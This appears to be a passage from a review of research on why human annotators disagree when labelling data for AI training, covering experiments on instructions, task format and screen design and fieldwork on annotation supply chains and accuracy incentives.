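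Demographic information is a poor substitute for knowing who the annotator is. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that prompt features explained 27% of the variation in harm ratings. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. For example, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Much of the remaining variation could be personal habit, passing mood or carelessness, which can't be separated when each person rates a prompt only once.

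### Who decides what the cause was

People who assign causes to earlier disagreements are also annotators, and they can disagree about the causes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having three members of their team independently assign causes to 50 new contested pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref, just above Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, below it. The three had worked on the list of causes together, which may have raised their agreement.

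Most of the other diagnoses were checked less thoroughly. A single researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might classify their borderline PRISM cases differently.

Chua and colleagues asked annotators to give their reasons as they worked, which collects the explanation closer to the time of the decision. Researchers still have to interpret the reasons, and people can choose first and justify the choice afterwards. An annotator who preferred the 53-word necklace reply might call it "clearer", which could refer to its length, format or advice. To test whether length caused the disagreement, a researcher would have to change the length, keep the advice the same, and see whether the annotators still disagreed.

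## Experiments that change the instructions, the format or the stated purpose

Experiments can identify causes of disagreement better than reading contested labels afterwards, which can suggest why people disagreed but rarely rules out other explanations. Researchers give the same items to different groups of annotators, change one thing about the task, and compare the labels. If annotators are assigned to versions at random, any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

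### Describing an item or judging it

Suppose a block of flats bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and the landlord wants a model that enforces the ban from photographs. The landlord could ask annotators whether each dog has any of the three features and let a computer apply the rule, or show annotators the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it. Logically, both methods should give the same answer.

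Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with the dog rule, a dress code, a school meal policy and a set of guidelines for online comments. For each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each version of the question. In total, 3,373 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Those who answered only about features did not see the rule, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any of the three features as a violation. Those who saw the rule gave a verdict and then marked which features justified it.

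The feature questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two versions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among the meals that annotators already disagreed about, the figure was 63%.

Some of this could come from mistakes adding up across questions. If an annotator wrongly says "yes" to each of three questions 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But the annotators who judged the rule were also less likely to say that individual features were present, for 11 of the 12 features. They might have adjusted those answers to fit a verdict they had already given. This is less likely because, in a smaller check, verdicts did not differ significantly when people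 gave them after judging the features instead of before.

People who saw the rule may also have answered differently because they knew more about the situation. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third version, which asked only about features but explained what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school. The answers still differed from the verdicts of people who judged whether the rule was broken. For meals and dogs, the explanation made no significant difference to the answers.

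The researchers suspect that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict could do more harm than a wrong description of a dog, but they did not test this. They also released the versions in successive batches instead of randomly assigning workers to them, so the groups may have differed slightly, although the gap remained after they adjusted for age and gender.

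Measures of agreement can miss an effect like this. Suppose 60% of annotators say that a dog is large, but only 40% say that it breaks the rule. Two annotators chosen at random would agree 52% of the time on either question, even though the majority answers yes to the first and no to the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained models on each set of labels and tested them on verdicts about new items. Models trained on the feature answers were less accurate than models trained on the verdicts, and they wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the data. The test used human verdicts as the correct answers, which suits a landlord who wants to reproduce human decisions. Someone who wanted a plain description of each dog would need the feature answers.

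### Purpose and effort

Telling annotators the purpose of a task can also affect how hard they work. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk to mark the centres of cells in medical images. One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. Another marked "objects of interest" and was given no reason. A third was also given no reason and was told that the researchers would discard their work.

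People who knew the purpose were more likely to label at least five images (46%, compared with 37% of those who were given no reason), but they were not significantly more accurate. People whose work would be thrown away labelled about as many images as those given no reason, but the share of cells they marked within two pixels of the centre was 7 percentage points lower.

The stated purpose in this experiment did not affect which cells workers should mark, so the results are about motivation. The purpose does help determine the right label when an annotator chooses between the two ibuprofen replies.

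### What annotators believe about the model

Annotators who share a goal may still disagree because they have different expectations of how well the model they are training will perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but the inland road is better for one that will copy the route imperfectly.

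They express this as a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the scores depend on the annotator's beliefs. The probability of preferring drive 1 to drive 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(S_1 - S_2)}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad S = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$ is the advantage of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ over the car's usual behaviour, if the car afterwards drives as the annotator expects. The factor $\gamma$ gives later actions less weight, and $\alpha$ sets how closely choices follow the scores. Two annotators with the same values and the same videos can have different scores for the same drive because they expect the car to drive differently afterwards.

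To test whether beliefs matter in practice, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one drive was faster and the other left more room for error.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was fairly small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who had seen the crashes preferred more cautious driving would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

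The evidence is limited. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Participants wrote worse assessments of the car after watching the crash video, so it did change their beliefs, but it may also have made them favour caution whatever they thought of the car. The researchers compared the groups' average choices, which does not show whether either video made people agree more with each other.

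A simulation tested how annotators' mistaken beliefs about an agent would affect its training. The agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and it made random moves at a fixed rate. Simulated annotators chose between routes according to what they believed that rate was. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average return of 7.92 with annotators who knew this and 3.49 or less with those who were mistaken. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which earned 3.11 with annotators who thought it never did and 1.47 with those who knew the real rate.

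Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a model's known limitations. For a chatbot, this could mean telling them how often it gets doses wrong, since an annotator who expects such mistakes has a reason to prefer the cautious reply. The study did not test whether chatbot annotators respond to such information as the driving participants did.

### Asking for a view or setting a policy

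*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone collecting labels on a subjective question should decide in advance whether to ask annotators for their own views or have them apply one view set out in the guidelines. The paper calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive.

A descriptive dataset works like an opinion survey. It can show that people in different countries disagree about sexually explicit language but not about support for mass murder. But a survey needs many respondents. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, for only 15 examples. Sincere minority views are also hard to tell from mistakes, because no label counts as wrong.

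The prescriptive approach suits a company that has to enforce a content policy. Disagreement then means that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the company can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But somebody has to choose which view to encode, and may ignore minorities. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets contain too few opinions to work as a survey and have guidelines too vague to enforce a policy.

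Their experiment assigned 60 annotators at random to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

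The last two groups answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines must account for the rise in agreement. The less common label's share of answers, calculated from the raw agreement and kappa, was about 17% in the group with the detailed guidelines and about 20% in each of the others, so agreement did not rise because the group gave nearly every post the same label. The main change was in which posts received the less common label.

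The group with the short definition is the most informative about ordinary projects. Its members were supposed to apply criteria, but they disagreed as much as people who gave their personal opinions, and mostly about the same posts. Annotators can fall back on their own views even when a definition seems clear to the person who wrote it.

The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot rule out a shared misreading of the detailed guidelines.

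### Examples in the guidelines

Guidelines often include worked examples, and annotators can pick up unintended patterns from them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, using 14 benchmarks for which people wrote questions instead of choosing labels. For each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' example questions. On average, 73% of the examples followed that pattern, as did about 60% of the questions people then wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the examples used a particular wording to ask for the name of a person or thing, as did nearly 60% of the collected questions.

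These figures alone don't prove that the examples were responsible, since some tasks naturally call for certain phrases. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students in language processing write questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with and without examples.

| Task | Dominant phrase | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
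| What an expression refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The participants also used about twice as many different patterns without examples. With only ten people, the percentages are rough, but both changes are large and in the expected direction. The 38% also shows that "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so not all repetition in a dataset comes from its examples.

Models trained only on questions that followed the dominant pattern did worse on other questions. For the smaller models, the average score fell from 55.9 to 42.2. After training on all the questions, the difference shrank to four points, and to between one and two for larger models. A benchmark full of questions like its examples can therefore make a model look somewhat better at the task than it is.

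Choosing a label leaves less room for imitation than writing a question, so these figures don't transfer directly to preference data, but the risk is similar. If the better reply is also the longer one in every example, annotators may learn to choose the longer reply. They would then agree with each other more, and their supervisors might take this as a sign that the examples had worked.

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, found a way to choose more useful examples. They point out that even "Is there a dog in this image?" is unclear. Does a wolf count, or a toy? A company that trains self-driving cars would care only about animals to avoid, but an online shop might want the toys. Their method has three steps:

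1. Annotators read the draft guidelines and search the internet for images whose correct label is unclear. They give each image a short tag that names the problem.
2. The person who commissioned the work labels some of these images, and the answers go into the guidelines.
3. Annotators label the real data with the revised guidelines.

In six image-labelling tasks on Mechanical Turk, the revised guidelines made labels more accurate, as measured against expert labels. The improvement therefore reflects more than annotators copying each other. Annotators also did better with the ambiguous examples than with randomly chosen ones.

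The method also divides the work sensibly, because annotators are good at noticing what guidelines leave out and only the client can say what it wants.

### Rating replies singly or in pairs

Developers usually ask annotators to compare two replies, partly because they believe that people compare more reliably than they rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs of replies from the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Two of 33 graduate students labelled each pair, in both formats at different times. In one, they rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better reply, or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left the meaning of "quality" open.

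Overall agreement was similar whether students compared replies directly or rated them separately. Two students had the same preference for 54% of pairs when the researchers worked out preferences from the separate ratings, and for 59% when the students compared the replies directly. Weighted kappa was 0.38 and 0.40 respectively. For the strength of the judgements, agreement was slightly higher with separate ratings (0.48) than with direct comparison (0.43).

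However, the two formats often produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, although most mismatches involved a tie in one format rather than a reversal. Students also disagreed about different items in each format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if two students' scores differed by at least three points, which applied to about 10% of items in the rating format and 13% in the comparison format. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

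Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every condition, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. The overlap between the two disputed sets is higher than the 0.11 or so expected if they were unrelated, so some items really were harder in both formats. More importantly, nobody labelled the items twice in the same format. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks even when the task stayed the same. With only two students per item, a few such changes could move many items in or out of the disputed set, so some of the apparent effect of format is probably ordinary inconsistency.

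A project should be careful about calling an item "ambiguous" because two annotators disagreed about it once. Rewording the question, or asking it again, might change which items they disagree about.

### Screen design and order

The layout of the screen can affect labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen designs and collected three labels per tweet under each design. All annotators saw the same definitions and examples.

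| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators applied each label least often when the two questions appeared on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is also the most common, since it takes the fewest clicks. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

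In the last two designs, annotators identified more cases for each question when they answered it in the first half of the session. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes a related result, that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. Tiredness or practice could explain this. Early evidence also suggests that a tweet seems less hateful after a worse one. Projects usually shuffle the items so that order doesn't bias the same tweets every time, but shuffling can add to disagreement because two annotators will see the same tweet after different ones.

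Kern and colleagues compared the designs tweet by tweet, using each design's majority label. Krippendorff's alpha between designs ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These values reflect differences between annotators as well as between designs, because each design had its own annotators and no design was repeated. The shares of positive labels in the table are better evidence of an effect of design, because each share is based on about 9,000 labels.

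The researchers also trained versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the individual labels from each design. When they tested the models on labels from all five designs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative labels) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. A model did no better on labels from its own design than on those from the others. The models' predictions about hate speech agreed with each other more than the majority labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have smoothed out some of the differences in how the designs labeled individual tweets, but the choice of screen still affected what the models learned.

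Task format may affect supervisors too. In another experiment, Beck gave people labels that supposedly came from an AI system and asked them to correct the mistakes. They corrected fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the error. Reviewers who must type a replacement for each label they reject might therefore accept more wrong labels, which would lower the overturn rate.

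### Do clearer instructions remove disagreement or hide it?

The best evidence that clear instructions remove disagreement comes from the two groups in Röttger's experiment who had to apply criteria for hate speech. The group with detailed guidelines disagreed less than the group with a short definition, who had to guess where the line was. Disagreements between those guesses carried no information about the policy, so a company that will enforce its policy anyway loses little by removing them. The experiment gives no evidence about accuracy, but Pradhan and colleagues found that their revised guidelines also brought labels closer to the experts'.

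The same experiment by Röttger and colleagues also provides the best evidence that instructions hide disagreement. Chance decided who received the detailed guidelines, so the people who did presumably held much the same range of opinions as the people who gave their personal views. We can work out how many of their labels must have differed from those views. If a share $h$ of people would personally call a post hateful, two of them disagree with probability $2h(1-h)$. If a share $g$ call it hateful under the guidelines, two of them disagree with probability $2g(1-g)$. At least $|h - g|$ of the people must then answer the two questions differently, and

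$$|h - g| \;\ge\; |h(1-h) - g(1-g)|$$

Two people disagreed on 26.1% of posts when they gave their own views and on 6.3% when they followed the guidelines. A disagreement can become an agreement only if at least one of the two labels changes. So, apart from sampling error, at least 9.9% of the labels given under the guidelines (half the difference) were different from the ones the same person would have given as a personal view. The true share could be much higher. The finished dataset would not show this, and a reader who saw a kappa of 0.78 might conclude that people broadly agree about what is hateful.

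Both answers can be right, because they concern different disagreements. Guidelines can settle disagreements about what the client wants, but when annotators differ in their values, guidelines only stop them from recording the difference. Even disagreements about the client's wishes are not always settled. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case and that annotators' biases can survive explicit instructions.

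A project that needs both kinds of information can collect both. For the medication item, it could ask annotators which reply the policy favours and which they would rather receive. The policy answers could train the reward model, and the client could use the personal ones to see how many annotators prefer a reply that its policy does not favour. The experiments on screen design suggest varying the order of the questions between annotators, in case the first answer affects the second.

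## What annotators and supervisors say about purpose, instructions and authority

In commercial annotation, a client usually writes instructions for a manager at another company, who briefs a team leader, who briefs the annotators, whereas participants in an experiment get their instructions directly from the researcher. Researchers have interviewed and worked alongside people in this commercial chain to find out where instructions lose their meaning, and who gets their way when an annotator and a client disagree.

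### From carmaker to annotator

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, studied the supply chain for automated driving. Between October 2024 and April 2025 they interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. (Their participant list has 19 people, one of whom gave two interviews.) The companies included a carmaker, suppliers of driving software and a firm that labels data.

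The researchers sorted the problems that came up repeatedly into 18 types of error. Four of them concern disagreement and instructions.

| Type of error | Meaning | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between annotators | People give the same item different labels | Annotators judge an object differently depending on its distance or shape, and a second person has to correct the label |
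| Ambiguous instructions | People can read the guidelines in more than one way | An expert at the labelling firm objected to guidelines that run to 140 pages |
| Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators don't know what the dataset is for | Annotators told an engineer that they would do better if they knew what the labels would train |
| Misaligned hand-offs | Requirements change or disappear between teams | A carmaker's team explains details in meetings, and people forget them |

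These four entries overlap because disagreement is visible in the labels and the other three are possible reasons for it. A dispute over how to label one pedestrian could belong under all four.

Of the seven problems with consistency, ambiguous instructions came up most often, and annotators not knowing the purpose of the data was one of the two that came up least. These counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is, because the interviewees were mostly engineers, researchers and quality specialists, who would usually know what the data were for. The list of participants includes nobody whose job was simply to label data. The researchers also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, including mismatches between annotators' understanding and supervisors' expectations.

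A senior university researcher described a dataset whose guidelines asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word. Annotators interpreted it differently and were unsure, for instance, whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. The interviewee also said that carmakers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and that instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators.

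Saeeda and colleagues don't trace the pedestrian rule through each company, but it could have lost its meaning like this:

1. The carmaker wants the car to brake for anyone who might enter its path in the next few seconds.
2. The software supplier learns this in a meeting, and writes "mark all relevant pedestrians" in its order to the labelling firm.
3. The labelling firm needs a rule that annotators can apply quickly, so its guidelines define a relevant pedestrian as a person on foot who is on or beside the road.
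4. An annotator sees someone on a scooter, ten metres from the road and heading for a crossing, and leaves them unmarked.

Each company's version is reasonable given what it received, but the second step omits the carmaker's reason. A supplier's reviewer who attended the meeting would count the missing label as the annotator's mistake. A second annotator with the same guidelines would probably also leave the person unmarked.

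A testing expert at the carmaker pointed out that nobody can write explicit rules for unknown scenarios, so longer guidelines would help only with situations that somebody foresaw. An annotator who knew about the braking system could have worked out the answer for the scooter without a rule. The same expert advised against drawing boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance. An annotator who knows this can draw the larger box when the edge of an object is unclear.

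Translation can also change what an instruction means. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites Venezuelan image annotators whose apparent errors arose because some translated words referred to a slightly different set of objects in Spanish than in English.

These accounts show what experienced people believe goes wrong. Saeeda and colleagues conclude that such errors make driving systems less reliable, but they did not measure any model's performance. The account of the "relevant" pedestrians comes from one person.

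### Knowing what the labels are for

According to Fleisig and colleagues, over two-thirds of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in a 2023 survey believed that knowing the purpose of a labelling task would help them, and more than half wanted more context. The survey, from Huang and colleagues' *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), asked what workers found confusing about annotation tasks. The answer options included the purpose of the question and the platform that would use the annotations.

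The survey measured what workers thought would help, and people may choose listed items that they would not have raised themselves. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, telling people the purpose of the task led them to do more work but not more accurate work, although the purpose had no bearing on which label was right.

Fieldwork suggests that annotators rarely ask about the purpose of their work when nobody tells them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two labelling companies in 2019. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The company in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The study includes 24 interviews, some with managers at three larger labelling companies and staff at a computer vision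 company in Berlin.

In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled photographs of damaged cars. They selected the damaged part, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The company's founder thought the client was building an app for insurers or car rental firms. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their work, did not know what the labels were for and had not asked. He said clients' instructions normally contained everything the team needed.

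An annotator may be able to outline a dent without knowing what the labels are for, but severity is harder to judge without knowing the purpose. An insurer estimating repair costs might call a scratch along three panels severe, while a rental firm checking whether the car is safe to drive might call it minor.

Ali's answer doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey. The company paid its freelancers per picture, which gave them little reason to stop and ask, and some may not have known that the purpose could matter. Language also limited the interviews in Sofia, because many annotators spoke little English and the researchers had to simplify their questions.

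*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) is based on interviews conducted between December 2020 and July 2021. The researchers spoke to 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars; ten people who ran or managed annotation projects in several countries; and 12 practitioners, mostly in the United States, whose work relied on labelled data.

All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, and many had joined because recruiters presented the job as a way into AI. Their initial training mostly covered how to use the software. Companies also briefed them before each project, but sometimes skipped the briefing when a deadline was close. People who joined halfway through a project learned by sitting beside someone more experienced. If that person had misunderstood a rule, the newcomer would learn the same mistake.

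The practitioners knew little about who labelled their data or how, and most had no direct contact with annotators. Two thought such contact unnecessary, but more said that knowing how the data were produced would improve quality. Only one worked at a company that told annotators how their labels had improved the model.

Indirect contact also delays answers to annotators' questions. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes two labelling centres where team leaders ran the daily work and managers passed clarifications between the team and the client. It reports that some projects there produced more than 50,000 annotations a day. If an unclear rule affected 2% of items on such a project, and the client took three days to answer a question about it, annotators would have to guess the labels for 3,000 items.

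### Who settles a disagreement

At the two companies that Miceli and colleagues visited, people usually settled doubts by asking someone more senior. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that annotators usually brought their questions to her, and she took the ones she could not answer to the team leader. The team leader could ask the quality department, which could ask the client, who had the final say.

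If five annotators ask the same team leader whether an SUV counts as a car, their agreement reflects only the leader's opinion. The researchers found that at both companies, asking a superior was more common than discussion among equals or comparing independent labels. When they asked what "quality" meant, people at every level said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expects.

In one project, annotators tried to guess what the client wanted even though they were free to choose the categories themselves. A large company in Argentina was testing several labelling firms before choosing one to count the vehicles entering a petrol station, and it let each firm decide how to categorise them. The team in Buenos Aires began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trailers as they watched the video. They wondered whether ambulances and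 police cars needed their own categories. Nati, the quality analyst, explained how they decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

The team was allowed to use its own judgement, but it was competing for a contract, so it had good reason to predict the client's judgement instead. Elisabeth also remembered an earlier project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong. She may have been, but the client could have corrected her in the same way even if the instructions had supported her reading as well as the client's.

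Miceli and colleagues interpret these events through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of classifying the world so that it seems natural. In their view, annotators' personal biases matter less than earlier research assumed, because clients decide most of what the labels mean. Annotators then come to regard the client's categories as self-evident.

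Their best example is a project in Sofia that labelled faces in photographs from people's phones. The client wanted each face labelled by sex, age group and one of seven "ethnicities": Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list has no category for most Africans or Arabs, and annotators could not sort many people into it by appearance. Yet Ali said nobody on the team had asked him any questions about the project. When the interviewer doubted that a photograph could show whether someone was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear.

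Annotators may therefore ask no questions even when a task is unclear. But power doesn't always explain why they accept a client's categories. It is usually obvious whether a photograph shows a car door or a bonnet. Annotators at both companies also said clear instructions and fewer categories made the work easier, especially when deadlines were short.

Annotators who do object may be ignored. Wang and colleagues interviewed an annotator who had labelled grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction that the original guidelines did not mention and that was hard to see in some of the images. The annotator replied that the distinction often didn't matter. If there was a fence between the road and the grass, for example, a car that kept a safe distance from the fence would never reach either surface. His supervisors dismissed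 his argument as laziness.

He was using what he knew about the purpose to question the rule, as an informed annotator might be expected to. He might have been wrong, since the client could have needed the distinction for something he didn't know about. But nobody told him of any such use, and the researchers did not interview the client about the case. Only one annotator in the study described a suggestion that a client had adopted, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling software.

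### Accuracy targets and unpaid work

Clients often turn their expectations into a required accuracy rate. Drawing on nine months of fieldwork in China, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* that workers have to construct and perform this kind of accuracy for clients. An earlier paper that appears to cover the same fieldwork, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), reports that the first author worked for nine weeks as an intern at a labelling centre and that the team formally interviewed 16 workers.

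Clients typically required an accuracy rate above 95%. Zimo, who had worked as both an annotator and a reviewer, said that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements", and that some clients set the rate at 98% and others at 99%. A reviewer, a quality inspector and the client's own inspectors checked each batch in turn, and any of them could send it back. The client's inspectors sometimes also tested the data with algorithms. Workers who missed the standard could face pay deductions, suspension or compulsory unpaid retraining.

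An annotator can miss such a target without making a mistake. Suppose the guidelines settle 90% of items, and the annotator and the reviewer always agree on those. On the other 10%, each makes a reasonable judgement, and they agree half the time. The annotator's measured accuracy is

$$0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.95$$

To reach 98%, the annotator must match the reviewer on 80% of the unsettled items. The guidelines don't contain the answers to these items, so the annotator has to learn what this reviewer tends to choose.

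Pay strengthens the incentive to match the reviewer. Suppose an annotator earns $w$ for each label the reviewer accepts and nothing for the others. If the annotator thinks the reviewer will choose A with probability $q$, the annotator expects to earn $qw$ by choosing A and $(1-q)w$ by choosing B. The annotator's own opinion affects this choice only if it helps to predict the reviewer's.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose an annotator believes the detailed reply is more helpful, but the reviewer has overturned three of the last four choices like it. At 20 cents per accepted label, choosing the detailed reply would earn about 5 cents on average, and choosing the cautious one about 15. If the annotator switches to cautious replies, the overturn rate will fall and agreement will rise within a few weeks. A manager would think the annotator had improved, and the dataset would no longer show that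 anyone preferred the detailed reply.

This is harmless, or even useful, if the reviewer correctly applies a rule the client wants, because the annotator learns the rule. It does damage if the reviewer has misunderstood the client, or if the client wants to know what annotators really think. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) quotes one set of instructions that told annotators that the client valued their individual opinion and would review each result. Annotators with an unusual opinion could not know whether it would pass. Another set warned that anyone whose answers were not careful and accurate would lose access to the job. Miceli and Posada point out that "accurate" in such messages means what the client believes to be true.

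Some projects judge annotators by their agreement with each other instead of with a reviewer. Harvey and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which managers often treated all labels with low agreement as errors, then rejected the work of many annotators and refused to pay for it. Under this rule, the safest answer is the one the annotator expects most others to choose. Annotators who sincerely read the task differently would lose money if they labeled it that way, so they would have to imitate the majority or leave.

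Annotators can also lose future work when their work is rejected. On Mechanical Turk, each worker has an approval score, and many tasks are open only to workers who meet certain requirements. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes clients who reject work in bulk when they don't get the results they expected, which lowers the scores of careful and careless workers alike. The survey draws on language tasks recorded over time and on what workers wrote about them on a forum. Some tasks had no instructions, and others were impossible to complete.

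A project that pays bonuses instead of withholding wages can create similar incentives. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators who described videos received base pay for submitting their work, and lost a bonus if a reviewer had to correct it. After three high-scoring batches, they could become reviewers. This rewards good work, but it also means that the next reviewers will be people who agreed with the previous ones. Reviewers earned between \$15 and \$35 per batch, with the highest rate for batches in which annotators were least accurate, presumably because those batches needed more corrections. If the accuracy figure depends on the reviewer's own corrections, this also gives reviewers a reason to find more mistakes.

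The interviews show that annotators try to predict what clients want. Fear of losing pay plausibly makes them hide honest disagreement, but none of these studies measured this. None compared labels from the same people with and without penalties, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### The supervisors' side

Annotators' accounts of disputes can be one-sided, and researchers rarely heard from both parties to the same dispute. For example, the Berlin company that Miceli and colleagues studied was not a client of the labelling companies they visited.

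| Study | People interviewed | Place | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeeda and colleagues | 20 experts in automated driving | Europe and the UK | Nobody listed as a full-time annotator |
| Miceli and colleagues | Annotators, managers and developers, in 24 interviews | Mainly Buenos Aires and Sofia | The developers were not clients of the companies studied |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 annotators, 10 managers and industry experts, 12 practitioners | Annotators in India, others in several countries | No observation of the work, because of the pandemic |
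| Zhang and colleagues | 16 workers, plus fieldwork | China | Little from clients themselves |
| Harvey and colleagues | 10 researchers | North America | No commercial annotators |

The researchers chose most of these people for their roles or experience, or because they could reach them. That is a sensible way to learn how a process works, but it can't show what share of annotators or clients would say the same.

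Supervisors' most common concern is cost. All 12 practitioners in the study by Wang and colleagues ranked data quality and the cost of producing the data as their top two concerns. They paid labelling companies partly to avoid recruiting and managing annotators themselves. Clients may also refuse to pay for the checks that would reveal a disagreement. On the petrol-station project, one person counted each type of vehicle to save time, and Nati said the client would not pay for a second person to check. With only one count of each type, the project could not have measured agreement.

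Training annotators was the largest single cost for *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. New annotators usually needed six weeks to three months of paid training to score at least 90% on test items. A supervisor who has paid for that much training in a shared standard has reason to object when an annotator departs from it.

Labelling companies compete on speed and price, and their managers pass the deadline pressure on to annotators. One annotator in India had a daily target that rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65, which cut the time for each image in an eight-hour day from 16 minutes to just over seven. Work that a reviewer had sent back did not count towards the target. Such deadlines leave annotators little time to think about unclear cases and managers little time to ask the client about them.

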